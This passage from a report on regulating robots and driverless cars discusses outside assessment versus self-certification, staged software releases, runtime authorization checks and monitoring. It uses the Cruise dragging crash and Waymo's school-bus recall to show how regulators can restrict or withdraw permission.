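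But prior approval would not necessarily catch that fault. A trial of 10,000 hours would have only about a 10% chance of producing an injury. The assessor would have to find the fault by examining the argument, the simulator and the near misses, which takes skills that regulators may not have. The UN workshop left the question of assessors' qualifications unresolved, which suggests that this is a practical problem even for cars. Approval can also make people too confident that a system is safe. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the UN rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

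Supporters of self-certification point out that the manufacturer knows the machine best and can correct a fault quickly. If every update needed a new approval, robots might run for months with a known defect while the manufacturer waited. Even without a defect, delaying a machine that is safer than what it replaces exposes people to the greater risk for longer. The Department for Transport uses this argument against a stricter standard for cars. Liability and the threat of a recall also give companies a reason to be careful.

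These incentives work best when injuries are easy to trace and the company will still exist to pay for them. The threat of a lawsuit may not deter a start-up with one product that could not pay the damages. A household fire may also destroy the log of what the robot did.

For the household humanoid, the better arguments seem to favour outside assessment of a limited part of the system before sale. An assessor could examine the protective functions, the fallback, the evidence for the simulator and the company's process for releasing updates, and leave routine changes within agreed limits to the manufacturer. The UN rules take a similar approach to cars. The European machinery rules partly overlap with this approach, but they make outside assessment depend on whether a safety function uses self-evolving machine learning. A robot with a learned policy and no learned safeguards could therefore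 be more dangerous than one with learned safeguards and still need less outside scrutiny.

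## When a permission lapses or is withdrawn

A licence or certificate applies to a robot as it was when somebody assessed it. Afterwards the robot's software, tools and surroundings change, and any of these changes can make the old evidence irrelevant without causing a visible fault.

### How evidence expires

The pallet robot's safety case includes the claim that the robot stops within 0.45 m with a full load. If the warehouse starts handling heavier pallets that raise the total mass by a quarter, the robot will need 0.56 m to stop with the same braking force, and the claim will be false even though every component still works.

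A knock to a camera can do similar damage. Suppose the camera is 1 m above the floor, and the software estimates distance from where a person's feet appear in the image. If the camera tilts two degrees further down than the software assumes, it will estimate that someone 3 m away is about 3.4 m away.

| Change | Assumption it can break | Tests to repeat in simulation | Tests to repeat on hardware |
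|---|---|---|---|
| New policy version | The robot approaches people as it did in earlier tests | All approaches, including dangerous ones | New paired trials |
| Longer forks or a new gripper | The robot's outline and its contact with loads | Turns and clearances | Turning, lifting and contact force |
| Heavier payload | Stopping distance | Approaches with the newly measured braking distance | Braking with the new load |
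| Camera replaced or recalibrated | Detection within 3 m | Effects of small alignment errors | Dummies at measured distances |
| New site | Floor, light and layout | The new layout | Braking and detection on site |
| New user group | Staff know how the robot moves | People who step out or reach in | Supervised trials with new staff |

### From a change to a full release

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. A change to the robot's body, its core behaviour or the hazards it meets may require a new evaluation of the whole system. A better average benchmark score is not enough reason to release an update.

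Suppose the pallet robot's developer has a new policy that drives more smoothly. An engineer first marks every claim in the safety case that the policy could affect, including the claim that the robot starts to brake in time.

The engineer then runs both versions through the same simulated approaches and looks for differences, such as later braking by the new version when someone steps out from behind a stack. In the test aisle, the developer uses a dummy to repeat the cases where the versions differed, along with a random sample of ordinary approaches to check how well the simulator predicts the new policy's behavior.

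If the results are good enough, the developer installs the new version on five robots. Each robot encounters people 40 times a day, so the five have 200 encounters a day. If the new version has a fault that causes one near miss in 1,000 encounters, the developer has only a one-in-three chance of detecting it within two days, but a 95% chance within fifteen. Releasing the new version to 100 robots at once would reveal the fault sooner, but the fault would cause about four near misses a day until someone reacted.

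The robots still running the old version provide a useful comparison because they work in the same season and with the same staff. The first stage also has to include the relevant conditions. If engineers monitor a robotaxi update only in July, when many schools are closed, the cars may never encounter a school bus.

Before the release, the developer should decide which results would justify widening it, pausing it or rolling it back. Rolling back means reinstalling the old version, which is safe only if that version still works with the current maps and hardware.

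### Matching the approval to the command

Change control fails if a robot runs software that was never approved or whose approval has been withdrawn. The open-source project RLSOK checks for such software. Its developer's August 2026 forum post, *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, argues that software may no longer have permission to move a robot even though it is still installed.

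Immediately before a command goes out, RLSOK is supposed to check that the software release, robot, controller configuration and approval status still match what someone approved, and to withhold the command if any of them doesn't. The design also includes permits that expire after a short time.

RLSOK compares configurations by digest, a fingerprint of their contents. In a recorded example in *Exploring Runtime Trust and Authorization Patterns for ROS2-Based Autonomous Systems*, RLSOK allowed the original configuration and blocked a changed one. It allowed the original again after the developer restored it, then blocked it once the developer revoked the release. The example used synthetic inputs and no robot.

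The developer also tested the check on standard robot control software with five mock joints. After approving the setup, the developer replaced the active controller with another on the same joints, and RLSOK's result changed from "would allow" to "would block". RLSOK only recorded these results and did not enforce them. The developer does not claim that the test shows physical safety, and acknowledges that the software does not capture all the settings at one instant or authenticate them. A controller could therefore change between the check and the command.

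All of this is the developer's own account. One forum member replied that the website and code gave them "no idea what this actually does". The idea is sensible, but these tests don't show how well it works on a moving robot.

A digest can also match when a camera bracket is bent or the floor is wet, because no configuration file records either. Withholding every command could make a walking humanoid fall, so revoking an approval should block new tasks but leave the fallback available. If permits last one minute, a disconnected robot stops taking new tasks within a minute of a revocation, but any network failure longer than that halts the whole fleet.

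### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a red light and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise (2024) commissioned and published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The times below count from when the robotaxi hit her.

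| Time | Event | What the robotaxi's software inferred |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The woman and the Nissan are on course to collide | It predicted both paths but did not consider a collision |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | It soon tracked her only intermittently |
| −0.8 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead | Something occupied the road, which led to a braking command half a second later |
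| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | A side collision |
| 1.8 s | It stops and almost immediately moves again | It still had to pull over |
| 5.8 s | One wheel has turned at a different rate from the others | The vehicle had a fault and should stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest with her underneath | It never identified her there |

According to Exponent, the robotaxi's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg just before impact, so the software located her beside the car and treated the collision as a side impact. It ordered the car to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal collision. The car was already in that lane, but a map error made the software reject the position.

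Exponent says in its summary that the robotaxi may not have been able to avoid the first impact. Koopman, citing a later page of Exponent's analysis, writes that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided it. That would have required braking from 18.4 mph at about 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, which is difficult but possible on a dry road. The car's second movement is much harder to defend, since Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

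Pulling over was a fallback meant to make the situation safer. Remote workers connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles, and this was their first pedestrian injury. That mileage was some evidence about how often the cars hit people, but almost none about what they would do after a collision.

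### What Cruise told regulators, and why it lost its permits

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that staff intended to show regulators a full video and let it "speak for itself", but connection problems interfered in three meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. City officials did see the full video and discussed it with Cruise.

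The California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle department, gives a different account in its suspension order. It says the footage it saw ended at the first stop, it learned of the second movement from another agency, and it received the remaining footage on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video the DMV had seen and did not interview the regulators.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, with immediate effect and no end date. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds: the safety of the vehicles, the need to act immediately, misrepresentation of safety information, and acts or omissions that made testing an unreasonable risk. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. It could still test with a safety driver, who could have stopped the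 car from moving again.

The crash happened under the deployment permit, but the department reasoned that test vehicles might respond in the same dangerous way. It also said that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to assess the vehicles. A regulator relies on the operator for most of its evidence, so an incomplete report weakens the grounds for permission even if the operator later fixes the software.

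In November, Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. The agency later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). Quinn Emanuel had found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. But Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that included intent to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

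### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on too soon. Waymo's favourable crash record did not reveal the problem, because none of these cars hit anyone.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software began to treat a waiting car as being in the bus's way, so the older feature made the car move. An engineer who tested only the new prediction method could easily have missed this.

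Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The company counted 12 citations linked to the fault and formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December.

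The recall report says the fix followed "successful validation", but doesn't give the number or type of tests. Confirming a large improvement from field data alone would have taken a long time. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 2,000, 12 citations in seven weeks is about one per 1,200 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the fix had cut that rate to a tenth, the cars would need around 35,000 encounters without a citation, which would take about four months. Replayed encounters and staged tests with a real bus could provide evidence sooner.

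The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations in the autumn. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, but by January at least four violations had occurred since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

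Correcting the August fault could not prevent a later incident, because its immediate cause was a remote worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January. The car prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

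On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's remedy for school bus violations was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that a majority of incidents came after the remedy date. The query is not a finding that the remedy was inadequate, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

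Even if most incidents came after the fix, the fix may have reduced their rate, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. For example, 20 incidents in two months followed by 30 in eight school months would be a fall of over 60% in the monthly rate. But cars would still have kept passing school buses, which the recall was supposed to prevent.

### What monitoring has to record

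An operator who records only collisions would miss the school-bus fault. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops, repeated attempts, abnormal contact, human corrections and tasks completed unsafely. The operator should also count refused actions and departures from the operating domain. If the pallet robot's gate refuses twice as many commands after an update, the new policy may be worse or the gate may be faulty, so the operator should investigate.

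Besides a measure of exposure, these counts need evidence from outside the machine. If Waymo's log had relied on the remote worker's "No", it would have shown no violation on 12 January, but the cameras on the bus recorded one.

Cruise had the necessary evidence within seconds, but it did not reach the right people. Its remote workers could see the car pulling over, but the first clips the car sent left out the dragging. The full video was available at 2:14 a.m., but staff were not notified until 6:28. At 3:45, an engineer worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Recording should therefore continue until the machine is at rest, and an injury should alert someone with the power to stop the fleet.

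For each condition that an operator monitors, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks for the assumption, the signal, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and the person responsible. For the pallet robot, the assumption is that it can brake within 0.45 m at full speed and load. The software could measure the distance of every stop made under those conditions. If one exceeds 0.45 m, the software could immediately limit the robot to 0.8 m/s until the site engineer has inspected the brakes.

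The threshold is harder to set for events that also occur in normal operation. Suppose the pallet robots average one near miss a week, and an update triples the rate. If the operator pauses them after three near misses in a week, it has a 58% chance of catching the increase in any given week, but it will also have about four false alarms a year. A threshold of five reduces false alarms to about one every five years, but lowers the weekly chance of catching the increase to 18%.

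### Who can withdraw permission, and how fast

People who notice a problem with a machine often lack the power to stop it. Austin's school district recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses, but could only ask the company to keep its cars away while the buses were running. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient.

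| Who | What they can withdraw | How fast they can act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board software | The next movement | Milliseconds | Cruise's car moved again 0.05 seconds after stopping |
| Remote worker | One manoeuvre | Seconds, if the machine waits | Cruise's workers connected too late |
| Operating company | A software version, an area or the whole fleet | Potentially minutes | Cruise initially kept its fleet running, and Waymo did so while it prepared a fix |
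| State regulator | A permit to operate | Immediately, once it decides | California acted 22 days after the Cruise crash |
| Federal regulator | Approval of a defective design in effect, through a recall | Usually weeks or months | NHTSA was still examining Waymo's fix a year later |

The operating company can usually act fastest after an incident, but it loses revenue if it pauses service. Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet in service by calling the crash an extremely rare event. A rule agreed in advance, such as a pause after any serious injury until engineers know the cause, would leave less room for that argument. Streetsblog also says regulators should know what a remote helper may authorise, how the company logs it and how quickly the company can withdraw that authority.

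Withdrawing permission too readily can also cause harm. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph and estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the estimate is right, replacing the cars with human drivers could make some injuries worse. In a home, someone who relies on a robot to get out of bed could be stranded if the manufacturer disabled it overnight. Companies may also report fewer near misses if every report leads to a suspension.

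Restricting a permission often disrupts operations much less than withdrawing it entirely. Keeping robotaxis off school-bus routes for four hours on each of 180 school days would affect about 8% of the hours in a year, though these include some of the busiest. The pallet robot could keep working at a lower speed, or only in aisles closed to people. Such a restriction helps only if it covers the cause of the problem. Cruise's cars could have hit a pedestrian on any street at any hour, so limiting where or when they drove would not have made them safe until engineers had corrected how the cars responded to a collision.
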